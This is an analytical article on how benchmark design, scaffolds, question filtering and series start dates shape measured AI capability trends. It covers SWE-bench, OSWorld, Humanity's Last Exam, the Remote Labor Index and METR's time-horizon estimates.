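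This is a much stronger test than the earlier ones, because it uses models at the floor to predict scores well into the rise. It also changes the interpretation of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on GSM8K, since the small models' abilities contained enough information to predict the later scores. But finishing a partly written solution is a different skill from solving a problem from scratch. The fitted curve also allows the score without hints to stay at a constant floor until some scale, so its accurate predictions don't prove that the unaided ability was rising all along.

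### Jumps that occur inside a training run

On some simple tasks, a model makes progress for a long time without its performance improving. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a puzzle in which the input is a string of, for example, 50 values, each +1 or −1. The answer is the product of three of those values, and the network has to discover which three. Finding only two of them does not help predict the answer, because the third still makes the product equally likely to be +1 or −1.

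The horizontal axis here is training time. For most kinds of network, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. The loss was flat during the long stretch too, so a smoother score would not have revealed any progress. But the largest change in any of the network's weights since the start of training grew steadily throughout that stretch. The networks also weren't guessing at random until they found the answer, because then some runs would have succeeded almost immediately, and none did in a million trials. Barak and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified network, the error rate is at least 49% for nearly all of training.

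So the network changed gradually, but its ability really did jump. A researcher who can inspect the weights might be able to predict the jump, but no set of test questions of the same kind would reveal it in advance. It is unclear how many skills in large language models resemble this puzzle, which Barak and colleagues chose because partial knowledge does not help solve it.

More recent work shows that chance affects when a jump occurs. Every training run has a random seed, a number that determines its starting weights and the order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs grew gradually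 with size. A series with only one run at each size could still show a sudden jump, because one model might be in the failing group and the next in the successful one.

Suppose the chance that a training run succeeds is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% at five increasing model sizes. Average performance rises steadily with size. But a laboratory that trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a sudden jump, with only failures up to some size and only successes above it. Another laboratory using the same method would often see the jump at a different size.

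Zhao and colleagues tested whether scoring had created the two groups by replacing exact match with a continuous measure, the worst loss on any token in the answer. The groups remained. They also found a real minimum size. When they varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads (components that relate one part of the text to another) and held the other fixed, hardly any run could do the longer sums until the models had three layers, or two heads in each layer. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum, so a single series of models would usually overestimate it.

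The researchers found a similar pattern on MMLU with two existing language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They made 80 copies of each model, reset part of each copy at random, and trained the copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some copies of the smaller model scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the rate of random guessing. All copies of the larger model scored around 25% or more. The smaller model's copies still formed two distinct groups when the researchers measured loss. But the groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to reply with one of the four options, so the jump reflects learning the answer format more than learning the subjects.

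*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extended this work to the course of training, using ten seeds at each model size from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some capabilities appeared sharply and at random times, when a model learned which parts of the text to attend to for the task. Laboratories rarely train a frontier model more than once, so it is hard to know how much of this randomness remains at the largest scales. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the randomness shrank as models grew and nearly all the runs began to succeed.

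### How much of the abruptness is scoring?

Whether scoring explains an emergent ability depends on the kind of task. On BIG-Bench, 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. That doesn't mean scoring explains 92% of them, because some multiple-choice tests stay flat even when researchers replace those metrics. No study has gone through the full list of claimed abilities and separated the causes, so any single percentage would be a guess.

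Scoring probably explains most of the abruptness in arithmetic, short programs and school math problems, where a model must write out a complete answer. Larger tests and repeated attempts show success rates above zero for arithmetic and programming, and giving hints shows a predictable trend on GSM8K. The main evidence that scoring isn't the full explanation for such tasks comes from Hu and colleagues' experiment, in which improvement accelerated on five tasks.

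Scoring explains less of the sudden jump on multiple-choice exams such as MMLU. Models can score above zero by guessing, and the probabilities they assign to wrong options hide some of the increase in the probability they assign to the right one. Learning the answer format may also explain part of the jump, but probably not all of it. Du and colleagues found that models improved steadily from the start on RACE, a reading test that also uses multiple-choice questions with solved examples. They suspected that the results differed because MMLU is harder, since it requires outside knowledge while RACE supplies the text that contains the answer.

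Scoring explains very little of the jump in the hidden-product puzzle or in long addition, since the jump in both tasks also appears on a continuous measure. For long addition, averaging over many seeds turns much of the jump into a gradual rise in the chance of success, but there is still a minimum model size.

Researchers still differ on why these jumps are hard to predict. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats the unpredictability as inherent. van Adrichem and colleagues attribute it largely to a lack of information from small models, which better measurements can supply. Their forecasts support this view for mathematics problems, but the method needs a worked solution or a stronger model to provide the hints. Both may be missing for an ability that no person or model can yet demonstrate.

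## How do new tools and newly chosen tasks set the start of a benchmark's trend?

The experiments on emergent abilities used tests that even small models could attempt. Many newer benchmarks involve practical work, such as fixing a program or operating a desktop computer. The first score on such a benchmark depends partly on the software that connects the model to the task. It also depends on the choice of tasks, and benchmark creators tend to choose ones that the best current models fail.

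### SWE-bench and SWE-agent

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems that users reported in real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 such problems for it from 12 open-source Python projects. The model must write a patch, a file that lists changes to the code. The patch succeeds if the changed program passes a set of tests, including at least one that the original program failed.

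The projects contained 438,000 lines of code on average, far more than a model could read at once. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used a search program to pick files that looked relevant and put them in the prompt, a method called retrieval. The model then wrote its patch in one go, without running any code or opening other files. Even so, only a few models could take in enough text, which is one reason the series starts in 2023. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the problems.

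That score reflects the setup as well as the model. In the run that produced it, the search program found at least one of the files that needed changing for only about 35% of cases. When the researchers supplied only the files that needed changing, Claude 2 solved 4.8%, and it solved 5.9% when they also hid most of the code that did not need changing. Many patches also had formatting faults or did not match the code, so the patching software could apply only 43% of Claude 2's and 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's.

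*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, May 2024) replaced retrieval with a scaffold that gives the model commands to search the project, read a file 100 lines at a time, edit it and run programs. If an edit contains a syntax error, the scaffold discards it and prompts the model to try again. The table compares the two methods on the full benchmark.

| Model | Retrieval | SWE-agent | Gain in log-odds |
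|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.97% | not run | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 10.46% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 12.47% | 2.4 |

The best published retrieval score before SWE-agent was 3.79%, with Claude 3 Opus. SWE-agent raised the record to 12.47% with GPT-4 Turbo, which scored only 1.31% with retrieval, so the scaffold accounts for the whole rise. Among Claude models, the gain is split more evenly between model and scaffold. Moving from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus added 0.7 log-odds units under retrieval, and giving Claude 3 Opus the scaffold added another 1.1.

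How much the scaffold helps depends on the model. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo when both used retrieval but lower when both used SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues had developed using GPT-4 Turbo. They also got poor results with several other models, including Llama 3, which could take in only about 8,000 tokens, too few for a long session of reading and editing. A scaffold can therefore reveal ability only in models that are good enough to use it, and SWE-agent probably wouldn't have helped the models of 2020 much.

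Yang and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from letting the model run commands at all and how much came from designing those commands well. On an easier set of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% with retrieval, 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent. So a little over half of the gain came from letting the model explore the code and see the results of its actions. The average cost of a solved problem rose from $0.13 with retrieval to $1.67 with SWE-agent.

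These tests used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. A chart of scores by publication date would show a steep rise in the first half of 2024, whereas a chart by model release date would put the 12.47% score just a month after the benchmark appeared.

Later results mostly come from a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. As *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team created it because some original problems had vague descriptions or overly specific tests. A model could fail such a problem despite writing a reasonable fix. Removing those problems raises scores without changing the models, so a line from the first SWE-bench score to the latest SWE-bench Verified score somewhat overstates the improvement.

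### OSWorld and the need for screenshots

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) tests whether an agent can use a desktop computer. Its 369 tasks involve programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The agent controls a mouse and keyboard, and a script checks the result.

The best score in the original paper, 12.24%, came from GPT-4 working only from text. It read the accessibility tree, a list of the buttons, windows and other items on the screen with their positions. This series could therefore have started without models that accept screenshots. The table shows how much the results depended on the model's input.

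| Model | Screenshot only | Accessibility tree only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | | 2.69% | |
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V where images are used) | 5.26% | 12.24% | 12.17% |
| GPT-4o | 5.03% | 11.36% | 11.21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.40% | 4.81% | 5.10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.42% | | 4.41% |

With the accessibility tree as input, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 multiplied the score by about 4.5. Giving GPT-4o the tree instead of a screenshot multiplied its score by 2.3. The choice of input made little difference for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If Xie and colleagues had allowed only screenshots, the series would have started at 5.8%, the best screenshot-only score, and later progress in reading screens would have looked like general progress in computer use.

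Text-only models could have attempted these tasks before 2024, since GPT-3.5 scored above zero on them, but the test did not exist yet. Xie and colleagues needed about 1,800 hours of work to write the tasks and their checking scripts.

OSWorld's floor is also higher than it appears. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and an agent gets credit for recognising this. An agent that declared every task impossible would have scored 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input in the paper. A low score on OSWorld is therefore weak evidence that an agent can operate a computer at all, unless the analyst looks at the possible tasks separately.

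### Tasks that models have already failed

Some benchmark creators use existing models to decide which questions to keep. In 2019, Rowan Zellers and colleagues released HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a description of an everyday event. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that other models could not easily distinguish from the real ending. The best model scored about 47%, compared with about 96% for people and 25% for guessing.

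Humanity's Last Exam, from January 2025, collects expert-level questions from many academic fields. It excludes proposed questions that leading models could already answer when tested. The first published scores were below 10%. These low scores are weak evidence of how much the models knew, because this selection would have produced a low score at almost any level of ability.

Filtering out questions that a model answers correctly can also create an early rise. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering each of 400 candidate questions and no chance on another 600. The benchmark's creators run the model once on every question and keep those it fails. On average, that leaves 800 questions, 200 of which the model answers correctly half the time. The model scored zero on these questions in the filtering run, but in a second run it would average 100 correct answers, or 12.5%.

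This is regression to the mean: when luck contributed to an extreme result, the next result tends to be less extreme. If the model's chance of success varies between candidate questions with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, its expected score on a second run of the questions it failed is

$$\mu - \frac{v}{1-\mu}$$

In the example, $\mu$ is 0.2 and $v$ is 0.06, so the second score is 12.5%. If the model had the same chance on every question, $v$ would be zero and filtering would not lower the second score. If its answers never varied between runs, $v$ would be $\mu(1-\mu)$ and the second score would be zero. Requiring four failures instead of one would reduce the second score in the example to 2%.

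A different model can gain more than the one used as the filter. If a new model also correctly answers 20% of the original candidates, but its successes are unrelated to the old model's, it will score 20% on the filtered set. The record would rise from 12.5% to 20% with no improvement in average ability. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

Rerunning the models that filtered a benchmark's questions gives a baseline that already includes regression to the mean in their answers. GPT-4o, one of the models used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam, scored about 3% on the finished exam, including some lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Regression to the mean therefore cannot explain why later models score above 50%, so most of that rise probably reflects real improvement.

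Filtering also places the detection limit close to the best models of the launch year. In Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a question distinguishes best between models when its difficulty matches their capability. In their notation, the discriminating power of question $j$ is

$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c_t)(1 - z_j)$$

where $\theta_j$ is its difficulty, $c_t$ is the capability of the best models and $z_j$ is how far developers or models already know the question. The function $\phi$ is largest at zero. Filtering removes most questions with $\theta_j$ below $c_t$, which are the ones that could have distinguished between earlier models. It leaves many questions just above $c_t$, so the next few models can gain quickly. GPT-3 and GPT-4o would both score near the floor on Humanity's Last Exam, and running more old models on it would recover little of the missing trend.

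### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a score can rise from near zero. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 finished freelance projects in fields such as 3D design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic results reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026).

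Mazeika and colleagues did not describe removing projects that AI models could already do. For practical reasons, they excluded some work, such as physical labour and projects that require talking to a client. They also left out back-end programming, which is hard to judge on their web platform, and included much more design and media work than earlier agent benchmarks. Since models were already relatively good at programming and writing, this mix of projects probably lowered the first score.

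The setup changed as the scores rose. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the launch runs had a limit of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models had up to 24 hours per project and a limit of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. A second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 scored 15.8% under these conditions. Finding out how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models and how much from the setup would require running a 2025 model in the 2026 setup, much as Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo in two setups on SWE-bench.

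Even the 15.8% was uncertain at first, because evaluators had finished only 218 of the 240 projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Fable 5 a success rate of 16.1% on those 218, and 14.6% overall if it had failed the other 22. Success on all 22 would have given 23.8% overall.

The rise to 41.3% is more clearly an improvement in the model. Anthropic's table gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, released two months apart. A change in the setup could still have contributed, but both scores come from the same company.

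Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the percentage scale. The best score rose by about 1.6 percentage points a month from the launch to July 2026 and by about 6.4 points a month from then to November, four times as fast. In log-odds, it rose by about 0.23 units a month in the first period and 0.33 in the second, only about 1.4 times as fast.

Little is known about models from before 2025. The oldest models on Scale Labs' July 2026 leaderboard are from that year, and the lowest score is Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.83%, or two of 240 projects. GPT-4 might well have completed none, which would give only an upper bound on its true success rate. Even six successes in 240 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 5%, if the projects are treated as a random sample.

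A second measure in the original paper could extend the series back. Judges compare two agents' attempts at a project and choose the one closer to completing it, even if both failed. These choices produce an Elo rating, a scale on which a gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Newer models generally had higher Elo ratings at launch, although nearly all were close to zero on the main measure. If someone ran models from 2023 and 2024 and had judges compare their work, the ratings could show a trend that isn't visible in the success rates.

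Such a test would require deciding which tools to give GPT-4. The launch scaffold gave agents programs that generate images, speech and video, some of which did not exist in 2023. Running GPT-4 with these programs would help measure the model's own ability, while running it with the tools of 2023 would show what customers could have done with it then. The two choices produce different trends, and a trend that runs each model with the tools of its time could rise suddenly when a new tool appears.

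Forecasters also cannot estimate an older model's likely score from its METR time horizon, which measures the length of software task it could complete. The Center for AI Safety found that success on these projects does not fall as the human completion time rises. AI agents still struggle with some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but finish some long ones in minutes.

### Charts that start every benchmark at the same height

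A common chart puts many benchmarks on one scale by setting each one's first score to −1 and human performance to 0. Douwe Kiela and colleagues published a well-known version in 2021, and Our World in Data has a similar chart that uses −100 for the first score. If $s$ is a score, $s_0$ the first score and $h$ the human score, the plotted value is

$$z = \frac{s-h}{h-s_0}$$

The chart shows when models passed the human score on each test, but not the score at which each series started. HellaSwag's first result of 47% sits at −1, the same level as a first result of zero on another test. If the HellaSwag series had begun with a model that only guessed, the 47% would have appeared at about −0.7. The chart therefore leaves out nearly a third of the distance from guessing to human performance on HellaSwag.

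Starting a series later also makes the same progress look faster when scores are scaled so that the first result is −1 and human performance is 0. Suppose people score 90% on a test, and models improve from 10% to 50% in three years and then to 90% in the next two. A series covering all five years rises from −0.5 to 0 in the last two. If another researcher starts running the same test at the end of year three, that series rises from −1 to 0 over the same two years, which is twice as steep, although the models and their scores are identical.

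The human score is also uncertain. OSWorld's score of 72.36% came from computer science students who had not used the software before. Experienced users might have scored higher, which would lower every model's plotted value and could delay the date when models appeared to overtake people.

### First and latest scores

The newest results also depend on test conditions. R&D World (2026) compiled scores from company documents in June 2026, including 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam for Claude Mythos 5 without tools and 64.7% for Mythos Preview with tools. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in a separate run by the testing company Artificial Analysis and refused to answer 9% of the questions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

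Companies also move to new tests as scores on old ones approach the maximum. Vellum, a software company, discusses Fable 5.1's results on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to the original OSWorld. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes the model as the new leader in computer use, so the 85.4% below may no longer be the best score a model could achieve on the original test.

| Benchmark | Start | Main reason for the start or its height | First best score | Latest score |
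|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2019 | Creators kept endings that misled models of the time | About 47% | About 95% (2023–24) |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | Few earlier models could take in enough code | 1.96% | 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified (June 2026) |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | Researchers had built a working desktop test | 12.24% | 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified (June 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Creators rejected questions that models could answer | Below 10% | 59.0% without tools, 64.7% with tools (June 2026) |
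| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Researchers had collected finished freelance projects | 2.5% | 41.3% (November 2026) |

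## What happened when METR extended its time-horizon series back to 2019?

METR's time-horizon series first began with GPT-4, because earlier models failed almost every task METR had. METR then wrote much easier tasks and tested models released from 2019 to 2022 on them. Comparing the trend with and without these older models shows how much the late start affected it.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

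Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three suites.

| Suite | Tasks | Time for a skilled person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another |
| RE-Bench | 7 | About 8 hours each | Repair a neural network with scrambled internal representations |

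Software engineers and other professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Kwa and colleagues had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks themselves. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and for each model they fitted the curve

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

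Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% imply that its log-odds of success fell by about 0.7 each time the task length doubled. At that rate, it would succeed 33% of the time on a task of about two hours.

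The formula comes from item response theory, whose statistical models normally estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. METR instead bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, so it can express ability in minutes and fit each AI model separately. Adding an old model to the chart therefore doesn't change the horizons of the newer ones.

The calculation has no finite answer for a model that fails every task, as GPT-3 did on HCAST and RE-Bench. A lower horizon $h$ makes every failure more probable, so the best fit keeps moving towards zero.

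### The series that began with GPT-4

In their exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models released in 2023 and 2024, using only HCAST and RE-Bench. The horizon doubled about every six months across all nine models, but about every three months when they left out the 2023 models. Only two models were from 2023, both versions of GPT-4, so the choice between these rates depended on two data points. Growing from a one-hour horizon to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes 7.4 doublings, so the forecast is almost four years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one.

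An even earlier chart used HCAST tasks and models released within six months of each other. Megan Kinniment of METR described it in a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025). Extending its trend by just 12 months gave a 95% confidence interval of 30 minutes to two years for the time horizon.

A post by abstractapplic shows how the forecast changes when an analyst removes the early part of the series. Abstractapplic, who had contributed one task to HCAST, was worried that some models had seen the tasks during training, and so repeated METR's analysis with only the 32 tasks that METR had kept fully private. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had solved none of these tasks, so abstractapplic dropped those models. The forecast date for month-long tasks moved from before 2030 to mid-2039. Kinniment replied that the SWAA tasks were private too,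 and when abstractapplic restored them and the three old models, the date moved back to mid-2030.

Thomas Kwa estimated in the same discussion that the restricted analysis had error bars about 6.9 times as wide as the paper's, with a factor of 2.3 from having fewer tasks and a factor of 3 from the shorter period. With so few points, a late start can make progress look faster, as in METR's 2024-only trend, or slower, as it did here.

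### Adding tasks that take seconds

METR built SWAA to solve this problem. Three of the suite's five task families involve simple decisions, such as choosing a file, and the other two involve completing code and doing arithmetic. Kwa and colleagues had Claude write many of the questions, but all the tasks were written before they saw any model's answers, and they developed the prompt on a separate set of questions. They therefore couldn't select questions that would place the old models on the expected line.

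GPT-2 cannot use tools and only continues text, but that is enough for a short question. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein explained that one reasonable method is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. He added that this method does not work for much longer tasks.

GPT-2 scored 40% on SWAA, GPT-3 scored 65% and GPT-3.5 scored 95%, so all three models now had a measurable horizon. The doubling time for 2019–2025 was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For models from 2023 onwards, measured only on the longer tasks, it was 172 days. The first version of the paper had reported 212 and 191 days.

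The difference between 207 and 172 days is within the margin of error, and its effect is small compared with the more than thousandfold growth of the horizon over the six years. Extended back from GPT-4 to GPT-2, the 172-day trend gives GPT-2 a horizon about a third as long as the 207-day trend does. The three-month doubling time from the 2024 models fits the early data far worse. Starting from GPT-4's horizon of about five minutes, it implies that GPT-2 could only do tasks that take a person a few thousandths of a second. The early data therefore rule out a three-month doubling time for the whole period, but they don't show whether progress had reached that rate by 2024.

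The agreement between the six-month trend and the old models is better evidence than a good fit to all the data would have been. Kwa and colleagues estimated the trend before they measured GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so those measurements could have contradicted it.

Two studies that applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity show that long and short series can give different doubling times. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) covers about five years of models and tasks lasting from half a second to 25 hours, and found a doubling time of about five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a later study by Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Differences in the studies' tasks or end dates could explain the gap between their long-run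 estimates.

METR's extended series also starts at a date its researchers chose. Rein said they had only gone back to 2019, and he was willing to bet that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, could also do the easiest tasks.

### How much depends on the oldest models

The old models made the slope estimate much more precise because they are so far from the others in time. Adding GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to nine models from 2023–2025 makes the sum of the squared distances from the average date about 14 times as large, so the slope's standard error falls by almost three quarters if the scatter stays the same. Errors in GPT-2's horizon have an unusually large effect on the trend because GPT-2 alone contributes nearly half of that sum.

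METR assigned GPT-2 zeros on the longer tasks without running it. Kwa and colleagues considered this reasonable because GPT-3, a far more capable model, had also scored zero. Removing the zeros had a negligible effect on the results. GPT-2 already failed more than half of the tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, so the SWAA results place its horizon in the range of seconds, and failures on tasks of a minute or more do little to change that estimate.

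Guessing may also introduce error, because some SWAA questions have four options and METR's formula doesn't correct for it. If all of them had four options, the correction would lower GPT-2's score from 40% to 20% and GPT-3's from 65% to 53%. Correcting for guessing leaves the 2024 models' scores almost unchanged, so it makes the long-run trend steeper. Kwa and colleagues say that ignoring guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change the results.

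There are also few tasks between the longest SWAA tasks, at 30 seconds, and the shortest HCAST tasks, at about a minute. This matters most for GPT-3.5, which passed 95% of the tasks below the gap and 1% of those above it. Its horizon is therefore probably near the gap, and the exact figure depends on the fitted curve. But GPT-3.5's release date is fairly close to the average date in the series, so doubling or halving its horizon would change the doubling time by only about four days.

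METR also timed people differently on the two suites, which is a more serious concern. Outside contractors did the HCAST tasks in the same environment as the agents. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a web app built for precise timing, and their times exclude time spent gathering context. When METR timed people on a few issues from one of its own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained the code. If the SWAA tasks would have taken longer under HCAST conditions, METR has underestimated the early horizons and its trend is too steep.

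The table gives rough estimates of how such errors would affect the doubling time. The estimates use the release dates of twelve of METR's models and assume that the other horizons stay the same. The guessing estimate also assumes that the old models' log-odds fall by 0.7 per doubling of task length, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did.

| Change to the oldest points | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 207 days |
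| GPT-3.5's horizon is half as long or twice as long | 203 or 211 days |
| Every SWAA question has four options, and the scores are corrected for guessing | About 185 days |
| GPT-2's horizon is a sixth as long | About 180 days |
| GPT-2's and GPT-3's horizons are three times as long | About 250 days |

In January 2026, Kwa acknowledged in a piece for METR that SWAA is lower in quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K. But Kwa argued that the slope changes little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, which is the sixfold change in the table. The resulting doubling time of 180 days is within the published confidence interval. The 250 days in the last row is just outside it, so a consistent error in timing the short tasks could move the doubling time beyond METR's interval. The trend would still be much closer to METR's than to the three-month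 doubling time of the 2024 models.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calls the value of the early data points for forecasting questionable and prioritizes getting the newest data. That makes sense if the rate of progress has changed, because the old models then reflect a rate that no longer applies. If the rate has stayed the same, leaving out the old models discards most of the information about it.

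The extension also helps less with horizons at higher success rates. If GPT-2's success rate fell with task length as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. That could put it below one second, the length of the shortest SWAA tasks. METR's 80% trend had nearly the same doubling time as its 50% trend (213 days versus 212 in the first version of the paper), but this is weak confirmation because, as Kwa points out, both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and so are not fully independent estimates.

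### Do the short and long tasks measure the same skill?

Extending the trend means assuming that a three-second question and an eight-hour project belong on one scale of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues say that tasks under a minute test knowledge a programmer needs but don't require agency, meaning the ability to carry out a series of actions towards a goal. For example, a model choosing a file name doesn't have to run a command, read an error message or recover from a mistake.

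Recovering from mistakes is an important part of progress on the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 repeated an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. SWAA could not have recorded that improvement because its questions take a single step, so two models with the same SWAA score could have quite different horizons on longer work.

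One way to check whether the suites fit together is to compare success rates with task length. Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate across all the tasks fell by about 7 percentage points each time the time humans needed doubled. A straight line explained 83% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.83$). *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, objects that the line seems to fit only the SWAA tasks. In response, a reader repeated the calculation without SWAA and got almost the same slope, −0.076 instead of −0.072, but a much lower $R^2$ of 0.51.

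Kwa replied that a narrower range of task lengths should produce a lower $R^2$. If every task took people 47 minutes, models would still do better on some than on others, but length would explain none of the difference. This is a good answer to the complaint about fit, and the similar slopes are some evidence that length has a similar effect on both sides of the one-minute boundary. But the slopes don't show that the suites are aligned. Kwa and colleagues note that success drops abruptly between tasks just under a minute and tasks just over it, so moving from SWAA to HCAST adds difficulty that task length doesn't capture.

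There may also be irregularities within the longer tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that in METR's later 228-task suite, difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30.

### The steep step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

SWAA scores show that models were improving before GPT-4, but they don't explain the sudden rise in HCAST scores from 0% for GPT-3 and 1% for GPT-3.5 to 23% for GPT-4. If the S-shaped score curve were the only cause, the rise should be an ordinary size when measured in log-odds.

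| Step | Change on HCAST | Change on SWAA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Unknown | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | Unknown | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 1.4 | Unknown |

A score of 1% has log-odds of −4.6 and a score of 23% has log-odds of −1.2, so the step is 3.4. Both scores are rounded, and the 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the step could be between 2.9 and 4.1. Even 2.9 is twice the gain from GPT-4 to o1. That gain took almost two years, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out about a year apart.

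METR's formula can also be used to estimate what GPT-3.5 would have scored on HCAST if the trend had been steady. If HCAST's task lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 30 hours, and every model's log-odds of success fall by 0.7 per doubling of task length, then GPT-4's score of 23% corresponds to a horizon of 4.6 minutes, close to METR's own estimate. If horizons double every 207 days, a model from a year earlier should have had a horizon of about 1.4 minutes and scored around 11%, but GPT-3.5 scored 1%.

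This calculation is rough, but random error probably doesn't account for the whole gap. On 97 tasks, a score of 1% means solving about one task. One success in 97 independent tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, which is about half the predicted score. Many HCAST tasks are variations on one another, so the actual uncertainty is larger.

The tool-call format that GPT-3 could not handle in METR's scaffold may also have lowered GPT-3.5's score. METR tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a substitute for GPT-3.5, and it may have been worse at agent work than its score on short questions suggests. METR spent two to three weeks of engineering on getting good results from each of a few newer models, and made at most minor changes to the scaffold for the rest. More work on the older models might have raised their scores.

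The need to get every step right could also have made the rise steeper. GPT-3.5 answered 95% of single-step questions correctly, but at that rate it would complete a task with 20 such steps only 36% of the time if the errors were independent. If HCAST's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian's result suggests, models would also start to succeed on many of them at about the same time.

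GPT-4 may also have been a larger advance in agent work than the long-run trend predicts. The scores alone can't separate this from the other explanations. Testing GPT-3.5 on the shortest HCAST tasks with a simpler command format would show how much of the step came from the tool-call format.

### Why SWE-bench Verified gave a faster trend

Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. These horizons doubled about every 70 days for models from late 2023 to the end of 2024, compared with every 104 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that the human completion times used for SWE-bench Verified's easiest problems were too short.

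Nobody had timed people on the whole benchmark, so METR used contractors' estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. The contractors had sorted the problems into four time ranges. METR converted each range into a single time by taking the geometric mean of its endpoints, then had people attempt six of the problems as a check.

| Estimated range | Time METR used | Average time when people tried |
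|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (4 problems) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | Not tested |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes (2 problems) |
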